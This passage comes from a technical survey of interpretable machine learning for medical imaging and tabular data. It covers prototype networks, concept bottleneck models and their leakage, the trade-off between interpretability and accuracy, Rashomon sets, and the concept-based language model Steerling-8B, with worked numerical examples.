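P = 1/(1 + e^(−(y − 155)/100))

If the spiculated score rises by 10 points, y rises by 60 and the odds of malignancy increase by a factor of e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8. Barnett and colleagues trained this last step separately, so that the malignancy labels could not influence the margin scores.

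The table compares IAIA-BL with the original ProtoPNet and with an ordinary network explained by Grad-CAM.

| Measure | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for type of margin | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| AUC for malignancy | 0.84 | not reported | 0.87 |
| Highlighted area inside the lesion | 94% | 51% | 45% |
| Highlighted area inside the relevant part of the margin | 41% | 24% | 21% |

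Radiologists who estimated the probability of malignancy for the same test cases reached an AUC of 0.91. The test set was small, so none of these differences in AUC is certain. The 95% confidence interval for IAIA-BL's malignancy result runs from 0.74 to 0.94, and all the patients came from one health system.

The differences in the highlighted area are much larger, but the comparison is biased towards IAIA-BL, because it was trained to match the radiologist's marks and the ordinary network was not. Even so, more than half of what IAIA-BL highlighted lay outside the relevant part of the margin. The comparison with the original ProtoPNet may be the most useful result in the table. Both are prototype networks, but about half of what ProtoPNet highlighted was outside the lesion, so a prototype design does not by itself make a network use medically sensible features.

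In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) asked radiologists whether a network's prototypes made sense. They used digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a stack of images. The public dataset contains more than 22,000 scans, but only 200, from 101 patients, had the biopsy results and marked lesions they needed. The prototype network, ProtoPNet, reached an AUC of 0.66 for telling cancers from benign lesions, compared with 0.64 for an ordinary network with the same kind of backbone.

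Two radiologists then rated the network from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant acceptable. They gave the five benign prototypes an average of 3.4 and the five malignant ones 1.9. One radiologist found none of the malignant prototypes acceptable. The average rating was 2.85 for the similarity between patch and prototype in 22 matches, and 2.55 for trust in 22 classifications shown with their explanations. One radiologist said that parts of the explanations did not fit the signs radiologists learn to look for, and suggested that the computer was probably reading a different range of greys.

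Berti and colleagues blame the small dataset and expect better prototypes from more data. The low ratings can also count in favour of the design, because a network with an AUC of 0.66 does not deserve much trust and the prototypes gave the radiologists a reason to doubt it. But the ratings don't show whether the radiologists trusted the correct classifications more than the wrong ones. Researchers have studied people reading EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) to test a separate question, whether prototypes improve doctors' decisions.

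### Learning prototypes without labels

If a shortage of labelled scans is the main problem, *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) may help. It trains the prototypes on ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity, before anyone has chosen a diagnosis to predict.

The network describes each recording by its similarity to every prototype in a large collection. Contrastive learning then trains the network on these descriptions, using two recordings from the same patient instead of two altered copies of one image. A second term in the loss keeps the prototypes apart so that they don't all represent the same pattern. When a hospital has a diagnosis in mind and some labelled recordings, an algorithm assigns the most suitable prototypes to each label. Projection then replaces each assigned prototype with a real recording, or part of one, that has that label.

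Song and colleagues tested ProtoSSL on six ECG datasets. With as few as 256 labelled examples, it did better than prototype networks trained on labels alone, so it seems to reduce the amount of labelled data a prototype network needs. After fine-tuning, it also did better on the full datasets. People who compared the explanations rated those from ProtoSSL more highly, but the ratings measure how plausible the explanations are, and the explanations don't show why the backbone gave two recordings similar representations.

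### Why the network finds two patches similar

The main objection to prototype networks is that their backbone is as opaque as any other network's. A doctor can see which patch matched which prototype and how much the match counted, but not how the backbone computed the distance between them.

Suppose the representation of a skin patch had only two numbers, one for how irregular the border is and one for how dark the image is. A malignant prototype with an irregular border in a dark image is (1, 3). A patch with an equally irregular border in a brighter image is (1, 1), so its squared distance from the prototype is 4 and its score is 0.22. A patch with a smooth border in a dark image is (0, 3), so its squared distance is 1 and its score is 0.69. The network would give the smooth-bordered patch the higher score because its image is as dark as the prototype's. A doctor might notice that mistake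 by comparing the pictures. But if a patch has an irregular border and a dark image, the match looks sensible, and the doctor can't tell whether the border contributed to the score. In a real network, the representation has hundreds of unlabeled numbers.

*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) showed that this happens in practice. ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches are similar to the network exactly when they look similar to people. By adding noise too faint for people to see, the researchers made the network match a prototype of a bird's head with a bird's stomach, although it still named the species correctly. They also trained networks on data in which the images of some species were compressed and others were not. Similarity scores then fell sharply when they replaced a compressed test image with the original, although the two looked almost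 the same and nothing in the explanation showed that compression mattered.

The noise was a deliberate attack, which a hospital may never face. Compression is more worrying, because hospitals collect images from different sources and machines. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that anyone can see a stomach is not a head, but a comparable mistake in a medical scan would be much harder to spot.

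In 2025, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek went further and manipulated the prototypes themselves. They showed that a network can classify birds by their supposed similarity to parts of cars. The weighted sum still correctly describes how the network combines its scores, but the pictures no longer help anyone understand what the backbone has learned about birds.

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) adds evidence from unaltered medical images. It tested a prototype network on chest X-rays of patients with tuberculosis. The point of greatest similarity to the prototypes fell inside the marked lesion only about 12% of the time. That was twice the rate of two other interpretable designs, and the coarse 7 by 7 grid makes precise hits difficult. Still, a doctor who used that point to find the lesion would usually look in the wrong place.

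### How defenders can reply

One reply is to make the similarity more robust. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images, including images with deliberately misleading noise, made ProtoPNet harder to fool but also less accurate. This fits Rudin and Carlson's general point about machine learning that developers have to build in properties such as robustness because they don't arise by themselves. But developers can only train against the disturbances they think of.

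Another approach is to explain the similarity. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a method that changes properties of an image, such as its colour or texture, and measures how much the similarity to a prototype changes. A doctor could then learn that a match depends mainly on colour. This is useful, but it covers only the properties someone chose to test. It is also a post hoc explanation of a network designed not to need one, so Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies here too.

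A network can also warn doctors when what it has learned about a finding differs from their understanding of it. In GRAPE, a doctor can draw a box on the X-ray and name the finding inside it. The network computes the average similarity between the boxed area and the prototypes of each finding, and warns the doctor if a different finding scores clearly higher. GRAPE caught 85% of wrong annotations in simulations, but Khanbayov and colleagues report that it caught far fewer when they limited false alarms to a realistic level. A warning doesn't show whether the doctor or the network is wrong.

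I think the best reply is more modest than these, namely that a prototype network leaves people less uncertain than a post hoc explanation does. With a post hoc explanation, they may be wrong about which evidence the network used, how it combined that evidence, or both. With a prototype network, they know how it combined the scores and which patches produced them, but not why those patches scored as they did. Experts can also inspect the prototypes before a hospital uses the network and remove any that show background or healthy tissue. This is realistic for the 11 prototypes of IAIA-BL but hardly for the 2,000 of the bird network.

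That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than Rudin claims for interpretable models, which are supposed to provide explanations faithful to what they compute. Two pictures side by side give a readable summary of a distance computed from hundreds of numbers, but they leave out most of what went into it. IAIA-BL partly avoids this problem because its scores add up to a type of margin, which radiologists can judge for themselves. A radiologist who sees a smooth margin where the network predicts a spiculated one can reject that step without knowing what caused the error.

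## Networks that decide through named concepts

IAIA-BL uses one property that radiologists already name, the type of margin. A concept bottleneck model uses a whole list of such concepts. It first predicts a value for each concept, then predicts its output from those values alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the input, g turns it into concept values, and f turns those values into the output y. For a skin lesion, g could be a deep network that estimates border, colour and symmetry, and f could be a weighted sum like the ABCD formula. People choose the concepts in advance, as in feature engineering, but the network learns g from images in which experts have labelled each concept, so nobody has to write rules for measuring them.

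Training uses two losses. The concept loss L_C measures how far the predicted concept values are from the experts' labels, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the output is from the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the right answers with the experts' concept labels as its input.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the values that g predicts, so f can adapt to g's errors.
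- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the importance of the concepts.

If λ is close to zero, joint training is almost the same as ordinary training, and the concept values no longer have to match their names.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on two tasks. In the first, networks graded arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, they sorted 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table shows the typical error in the arthritis grade (the root mean square error) and the share of birds misidentified.

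| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the concept models were no less accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential model matched it with about a quarter of the training data. But radiologists use these same ten signs to decide the grade, so the concepts contain most of the information the network needs. On the birds, the concept models had error rates 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

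### Correcting a concept

An intervention is a person's change to a predicted concept value, after which the model recomputes its output. Suppose a skin network predicts values between 0 and 1 for an irregular border (b), many colours (c) and a symmetrical shape (m). It computes the probability of malignancy as

s = 2b + 1.5c − m − 2

P = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

For one lesion, the network predicts b = 0.2, c = 0.9 and m = 0.1. The sum s is 0.4 + 1.35 − 0.1 − 2 = −0.35, which gives a probability of about 0.41. A doctor sees in the image that the border is clearly irregular and sets b to 1. This raises s to 1.25 and the probability to about 0.78. A heat map might have drawn the doctor's attention to the border, but the doctor couldn't have used it to correct the predicted value of b.

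An intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which often accompanies arthritis without causing it. Removing the swelling wouldn't cure the arthritis, but correcting the model's estimate of it can still improve the diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted values with the stored labels. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. When they corrected all ten knee concepts, independent training gave the best results, because its f had learned from true concept values. But when joint training on the X-rays gave the concepts little weight (λ = 0.01), correcting them made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

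These simulations assume that the person making the correction is right, but doctors are sometimes wrong. Only studies with real users can show how much they would gain. The bird results are especially optimistic because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes, even though individual birds differ.

A doctor may also not know what value to enter. A value near zero can mean that a concept is absent, that the evidence for it is weak, or that nobody knows, as Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works on these models. If hair covers the border of a lesion, setting "irregular border" to 0 would wrongly mark the border as smooth. In the basic design, correcting one concept also leaves related concepts unchanged, though some later designs update those too.

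### When a concept value carries something else

Leakage occurs when a concept's value also carries information about something other than that concept. Suppose two lesions both have irregular borders and one is bleeding, but the network has no concept for bleeding. Joint training could lead it to predict b = 0.95 for the bleeding lesion and b = 0.55 for the other. Both predictions count as correct, because a value of 0.5 or more means "present". If the other two values are the same as before, the probabilities of malignancy are 76% and 59%. The doctor would think the network had detected a more irregular border in the bleeding lesion, when the difference comes from the bleeding.

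Leakage can also spoil an intervention. If the doctor correctly sets b to 1 for both lesions, both probabilities become 78% and the information about bleeding disappears. If the second lesion is benign, the correction makes its prediction worse.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* traces leakage to the use of "soft" values, which the network has not rounded to 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

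I(Y; ĉ | c)

This is the mutual information between the right answer Y and the soft values ĉ given the rounded values c. It measures how much the soft values reduce the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the rounded values are known. Suppose half of the lesions with irregular borders are malignant, and the network gives 0.95 to every malignant one and 0.55 to every benign one. The rounded value is 1 for all of them, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether each is malignant. The soft value removes that uncertainty, so the leakage among these lesions is one bit.

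Concept accuracy would not reveal this, but *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a test that can. Researchers order the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, then train a simple classifier on only the least relevant ones. If it does better with the network's predicted values than with the true labels, the predicted values must contain other information. They then add the other concepts one at a time and average the differences in performance.

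*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the design itself permits leakage. The concept loss trains each part of the representation to predict its concept, but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the worst case, the part named "irregular border" could encode the entire image, and the bottleneck would not restrict the information that reaches the final prediction.

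Their repair adds a third loss, which for yes-or-no concepts amounts to

γ Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the number from which the network predicts concept j, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If the concept is an irregular border, training therefore pulls zⱼ towards 3 for every lesion that has one, whether the lesion is bleeding or not. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise to zⱼ, which hides small differences that remain.

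They tested the repair on simple images of objects on a robot arm. The networks had to predict an object's shape from other properties, such as its colour and size. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, although both networks still predicted every concept perfectly. Nearly all of the first network's success had therefore come from information outside its named concepts.

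The repair worked less well on photographs. Almudévar and colleagues left some bird attributes out of the concept list and measured the share of uncertainty about them that the representation removed. The strongest penalty reduced this share only from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy in naming the species fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the share fell from 18.5% to 17.6%. The researchers acknowledge that removing all the extra information from such varied images is still difficult.

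In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage is benign and often necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A network can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list, unless it gets that information some other way. He proposes training the network to also give good answers when people have corrected all the concepts, and reports that such a network can use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

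This answers the complaint that leakage makes interventions unreliable, but not that it makes the explanation incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. But if f is a simple weighted sum and nothing leaks, the concept values fully account for the output. They may leave out information needed to diagnose the disease, and the model will then make more mistakes, but a doctor can see exactly which values produced the answer.

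### Concepts that always appear together

A concept value can also come from the wrong part of the image. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, note that earlier heat maps of bird networks often showed concept predictions relying on irrelevant areas. They suspected that the training data were the cause, because every photograph of a species in the bird dataset has the same attribute labels, even if the photograph doesn't show the part of the bird that a label describes.

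To test this, Furby and colleagues generated several datasets, each with 10,000 images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task was to name the poker hand. In one dataset they dealt the cards at random, and in another they chose hands so that each type was equally common. Both contained many combinations of cards. In a third, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, so a straight flush was always the two, three and four of hearts.

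The networks identified over 99.9% of the concepts correctly on all three datasets. In the heat maps, usually 70% to 80% of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card when the combinations of cards varied, but the share was much lower for most concepts when the combinations were fixed. The four of clubs was an exception, because it appeared in two different types of hand.

This results from how such networks are trained. Suppose a network estimates "irregular border" by weighting two measurements, one of the border and one of darkness, each either 0 or 1. In the training data, every lesion with an irregular border is also dark, and every other lesion has neither property, so the inputs are either (1, 1) or (0, 0). Starting from weights of 0, with the step size of 0.5 used earlier for the edge filter, training ends with weights of (0.5, 0.5). These give the correct value for every training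 image, but a light lesion with an irregular border would get 0.5 instead of 1. The concept "dark colour" has the same labels, so it would get the same weights, and the network would have learned one mixed concept under two names. To separate the two concepts, the network needs training examples with one property but not the other.

Training images that show a concept against varied backgrounds can also help a network distinguish the concept from the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, such as forest paths, and then changed the backgrounds in the test images. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept bottleneck models. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images had shown that attribute against several backgrounds.

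Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection of about 224,000 images. They used 13 findings as concepts, including fractures and fluid around the lungs, and trained some networks only on images with the same combination of findings. In those networks, the heat maps for different findings highlighted similar areas. Networks trained on the full range of combinations produced clearly different maps for different findings, and many of these maps overlapped the areas radiologists had outlined.

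The X-ray results are weaker evidence than the card results. Even for the best-scoring findings, less than 40% of the positive evidence lay inside the radiologists' outlines, and for some findings the networks trained on fixed combinations scored higher. Those networks had far fewer training images, which could explain part of the difference. Software extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. The heat maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which relies partly on guided backpropagation, the method that failed the original randomisation check.

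A hospital can't control which diseases occur together in its patients. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together because one condition causes both. Developers can look for patients who have only one of the two, but such patients may be rare.

### Concepts without hand-made labels

Labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of expert time. In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which adds concepts to a trained network. It uses concept vectors like those of Been Kim and colleagues, which need only a small set of example images per concept. If a lesion's representation is (3, 1) and the vector for "irregular border" is (0.6, 0.8), the lesion's value for that concept is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The developer then trains a new last layer on the values for all the concepts.

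This works only if the finished network already represents the concepts. Koh and colleagues tried using linear classifiers to read their concepts from ordinary networks. The typical error for the knee concepts was 0.68, compared with 0.53 in the concept bottleneck models, and the error rate for bird attributes was about 9% instead of 3%. If developers know in advance which concepts matter, it is better to train the network on them from the start.

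Other methods need no labelled examples. In label-free models, a language model suggests concepts for the task, and a network trained to match pictures with captions estimates how well each image fits each concept. Knab and colleagues also describe methods in which an algorithm first finds recurring patterns in the images and a person or a language model then names them. These methods can reveal features that nobody thought to list, but they can also produce hundreds or thousands, too many for people to check easily.

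Knab and colleagues separate the question of which concepts to use and what they mean from the question of how to connect each concept to patterns in the data. Even when a language model supplies suitable, well-defined concepts, the network can connect them to the wrong patterns. For example, Furby and colleagues describe a label-free model that reported "long tail with white stripes" for a photograph in which the bird's tail was hidden. The phrase suited the species, but the model must have relied on something other than the tail.

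*FI-CBL* (Utkin, Konstantinov and Kirpichenko, 2024) also keeps the expert labels but uses them more efficiently. It cuts images into patches, groups similar patches, and counts how many in each group came from images with a given concept. If 80 of the 100 patches in a group came from images labelled "spiculated", a patch in that group has an 80% chance of coming from a spiculated image. The method combines these counts across all the patches of a new image. Experts can add rules that change the probabilities, such as "if the contour is spiculated and there is dead tissue inside, the nodule is malignant". Utkin and colleagues report that their method beats a concept bottleneck model when training data are scarce. The counting is easy to follow, but a neural network still determines which patches are similar.

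*MedCORE* (Khan, Khan and Mahapatra, 2026), the newest medical work, combines several of these ideas. It starts from a backbone pretrained on medical images and their captions, and adds five named criteria for each task. For skin lesions, these are asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, dermoscopic structures and vascular patterns. For each criterion, the network learns which parts of the image to use, forms a representation and estimates how uncertain it is. It gives uncertain criteria less weight in the diagnosis. The table shows its accuracy on three public datasets.

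| Task | MedCORE | Same backbone, fine-tuned without criteria | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 89.2% | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Breast ultrasound | 96.1% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 84.3% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

These are good results for a network organised around clinical criteria, but they don't show that the network's criteria match their names. The training images had no labels for the criteria. Instead, a loss pulls the representation of the border criterion towards a phrase such as "irregular, asymmetric border with notching" and away from the phrases for the other criteria. As Khan and colleagues define it, this loss is the same whether a lesion's border is irregular or smooth. It can therefore train the network to associate a particular representation with borders, but not to distinguish an irregular border from a smooth one.

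MedCORE's criteria also form a much looser bottleneck than the concepts of Koh and colleagues. MedCORE represents each criterion as a long list of numbers instead of a single value, and it mixes information between criteria before making the diagnosis. The border representation could therefore include information about colour, and a doctor has no single border value to correct. Khan and colleagues leave expert validation of the criteria to future work.

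Checking what a concept means takes fewer labels than learning it. Experts could label a few hundred images and compare their labels with the network's values for the concept. The images would need to include unusual combinations, such as irregular borders on light lesions, because a concept that mixes border shape with color would look correct on typical images.

### When the useful feature has no name

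Even if every concept matches its name, the list of concepts may be incomplete. A concept bottleneck model can match an ordinary network only if the concepts capture all the useful information in the image about the answer. This is roughly true for the arthritis grade, which radiologists define by the listed signs. It is unlikely to be true for predicting sex from a photograph of the retina, because the known differences between male and female retinas may not account for all of the networks' accuracy.

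Developers can add missing concepts, but they first have to know which ones are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that label-free models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that automatically generated lists are incomplete too. Label-free models also need concepts that people can put into words and a pretrained network that has learned the specialty. Very long lists are another problem, because a doctor can't check three hundred values. Knab and colleagues describe attempts to base each prediction on only a few concepts from a long list.

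If the list remains incomplete, the missing information can stay out, at some cost in accuracy, or leak in through the concept values. A third option is a side channel, an unnamed path from the input to the output that bypasses the concepts:

y = f(g(x), r(x))

Here r(x) is whatever else the network has learned to extract from the image. Most work on these designs concerns images, but researchers have also built concept layers into language models.

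A side channel can restore accuracy, but it weakens interventions. Suppose the skin network adds the side channel's output, r(x), to its sum s, and r(x) is −1.6 for the lesion in the earlier example. The probability of malignancy is then about 12% before the doctor corrects the border and 41% afterwards. Without the side channel, it was 41% before and 78% afterwards. The doctor can see that something unnamed is lowering the estimate, but cannot tell whether it is a real sign of a benign lesion or a ruler in the photograph. The side channel may even contain its own estimate of the border, which the correction would leave unchanged. Koh and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and suggested training the side channel not to use information that the concepts already cover.

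A side channel is still easier to examine than leakage, because developers can switch it off and count how many diagnoses change. The hospital can do without the channel if few change. If many do, the named concepts explain only part of how the network reaches its diagnoses, and doctors have to rely on tests or post hoc explanations for the rest.

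## What interpretability by design costs in capability

A network becomes less accurate if its concept list leaves out useful information that nothing else supplies. Knab and colleagues, in their survey of concept models, treat a loss of accuracy as the usual result of making a network interpretable, while Rudin says that the loss is often a myth. The two sides partly have different data in mind. Rudin's strongest examples are tables whose columns already mean something to people, such as age or the number of earlier arrests. Concept models are mostly used on images, where a network has to form features before anyone can ask what they mean. Even on images the loss varies. Koh and colleagues' concept models lost no accuracy on knee X-rays but were less accurate than an ordinary network on images of birds.

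### Tables of meaningful variables

A model that predicts arrests from a table only has to combine a few numbers, and simple combinations often do well. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed that a formula with two inputs, age and number of earlier convictions, predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, and both were right about two-thirds of the time.

Results are similar for models trained on tabular medical data. In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, with more flexible machine learning models. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the flexible models had no advantage in AUC on average. They had an advantage only in the comparisons with a higher risk of bias, for example because researchers had tested the models carelessly.

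A weighted sum is too rigid when risk doesn't rise steadily with a variable. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here P is the predicted probability and b is a constant. Training fits one curve f to each variable, so a doctor can read from the age curve how much being 80 adds to a patient's risk. Some versions also fit a surface to selected pairs of variables. Rich Caruana and colleagues used such a model in 2015 to predict deaths from pneumonia, a task for which people had once accepted lower accuracy in return for transparency. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which averages hundreds of decision trees and is hard to follow.

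In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues published a broader comparison of seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The opaque models have also improved since Rudin made her claim, so it now has to hold against stronger competitors. TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts the missing answers without further training, and it beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In the same year, Nick Erickson and colleagues ranked models on 51 datasets in a benchmark called TabArena. The explainable boosting machine, a popular additive model, placed below the leading boosted trees and neural networks. But a ranking mostly reflects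 how often one model beats another, and a model can lose often by margins too small to matter to a patient.

*An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) adapts ProtoPNet to tables of patient records. The network, MEDIC, first sorts each measurement into ranges and learns where the ranges should lie. If it has two ranges for fasting blood sugar, centred on 5 and 9 mmol/L, the boundary lies halfway, at 7. Training can't adjust a sharp boundary by gradients, so at first each value belongs partly to both ranges. With a width setting of 1, a value of 6.5 counts as 88% low and 12% high. Once training has settled, the network switches to sharp ranges, and 6.5 counts entirely as low.

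MEDIC then selects small groups of these ranges, such as high blood pressure together with old age, and compares them with groups taken from real patients' records. Karolczak and Stefanowski report that MEDIC is competitive with widely used models on medical benchmark datasets. A doctor can read the groups in words, which is easier than judging whether two image patches match. But a small network turns each group into a list of numbers before the comparison, so the similarity is still not entirely transparent.

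### The Rashomon set

Rudin has a general argument for expecting an accurate interpretable model to exist. It concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of some type that perform almost as well as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime, a comparison that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001. If L is a model's loss, f* is the best model and ε is the loss of performance that people are willing to accept, the set is

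R = {f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Suppose L is the share of wrong predictions, the best model is wrong in 20% of cases, and ε is one percentage point. The Rashomon set then contains every model that is wrong in at most 21% of cases.

Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr argued in 2022 that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1% of all possible models belong to the set and that 500 interpretable models are scattered at random among the possible ones. The probability that none of the 500 belongs to the set is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Interpretable models are not really a random sample, so the true probability depends on how well they are spread among the others.

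The set tends to be large when the outcome is noisy. For example, whether a released prisoner is arrested again depends on later events that no record contains, so no model can predict it very well, and many different models do about equally well. This fits the results for COMPAS. For small decision trees, the argument doesn't have to rely on probability, because Rui Xin and colleagues showed in 2022 how to list every tree in the set and let people choose one.

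The argument is much weaker for raw signals. A Rashomon set of image networks can be enormous without containing any that people can follow. If a layer has ten units, reordering them along with their connections gives 3,628,800 networks with identical outputs, all opaque. Nobody expects short formulas over pixels to be accurate enough to belong to the set. An interpretable member would first need meaningful features, and the size of the set can't settle the dispute over whether a network can form those without losing accuracy. Labels are also much less noisy for photographs of dogs than for predictions of arrest, so there may be less room for simple models.

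The Rashomon set also creates a problem for post hoc explanations. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) cite research in which explanations of models with nearly equal accuracy contradicted each other, with the same feature counting for an outcome in one model and against it in another. So even a faithful explanation describes only the network that one training run happened to produce. They address this by choosing the concepts before training, so that every run has to express its outputs in the same terms.

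### A language model with named concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that tried this approach on a language model with eight billion parameters. Steerling-8B, which it described in August 2026, learns by filling in hidden tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary language model turns the text into a representation h and computes a score for each possible token from it. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

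h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + r

Each K is the direction of a known concept, which had a name before training, and k measures how active it is, from 0 to 1. Each U is the direction of a discovered concept, which the model forms during training without a label, and u is its value. The residual r is the rest of h. The model has 33,732 known and 101,196 discovered concepts, but in the finished model at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active for any token.

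The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits exactly into the same parts. Suppose h is (2.5, 0.8). The known concept "heart disease" has the direction (2, 0) and the value 0.9, so it contributes (1.8, 0). A discovered concept contributes (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a residual of (0.2, 0.3). If the last layer's weights for the word "infarction" are (1, 2), heart disease adds 1.8 to the word's score, the discovered concept adds 1.5 and the residual adds 0.8. The sum is 4.1, the same score the last layer computes from h directly.

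The training text of 1.2 trillion tokens was too large to label by hand, so Guide Labs used language models to tag millions of documents, merged the tags into named concepts and trained another model to label about 11 billion passages. Each label shows only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. Training compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For a passage of three tokens with values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for the concept, that probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. The concept can therefore become active on the wrong word without any penalty.

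Guide Labs also tested whether people found the names sensible. Volunteers or staff who saw only a concept's most typical words judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of cases. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted the words, giving the automatic names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text. In a separate test of what the trained model does with each concept, a language model rated how well the tokens the concept promotes most match its name, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

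The design also gives integrated gradients a less arbitrary baseline than an all-black image. The marker for a hidden token appears throughout Steerling-8B's training, so it can stand for "no information here".

The exact split covers only the step after the backbone. Someone can see that heart disease raised the score for "infarction", but not how the backbone computed heart disease's value of 0.9. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters. Most of the rest are in the backbone, which is opaque and also limits prototype networks. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

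The split can also make the outputs look better explained than they are. Before the model learned to follow instructions, about 88% of the size of its scores passed through concepts, but this figure includes both known and discovered concepts. A discovered concept has no name until someone studies it, so the share that people can read from the named list alone must be smaller.

### What the concepts cost Steerling-8B

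Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, taking most of their scores from the developers' reports. The other models used 2 to 16 times more computation in training. The table gives average scores for the base models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and for the versions trained to follow instructions on six benchmarks.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
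|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the "within approximately 10%" that Guide Labs reports. This is a respectable result given how much less computation Steerling-8B used. The gap is about 26% for the instruction versions.

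Neither gap measures the effect of interpretability alone, because the models also differ in their training data, design and amount of training. Some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses came from its training rather than its concepts. For part of its training, Guide Labs hid so many tokens at a time that the model's knowledge scores fell, and the text contained little mathematics and code. Further training repaired much of this damage. But more computation might widen the gap if the concepts begin to limit the model's performance.

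The scaling runs address this more directly. Guide Labs trained many smaller models with and without concepts, using two kinds of backbone, and estimated the best loss that each design could reach with a given amount of computation C:

L = aCᵅ

The exponent α is negative, so the loss falls as the computation C grows. For an ordinary next-word model, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. Ten times more computation would therefore cut the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the kind of backbone Steerling-8B uses, the reductions would be about 11% and 15%.

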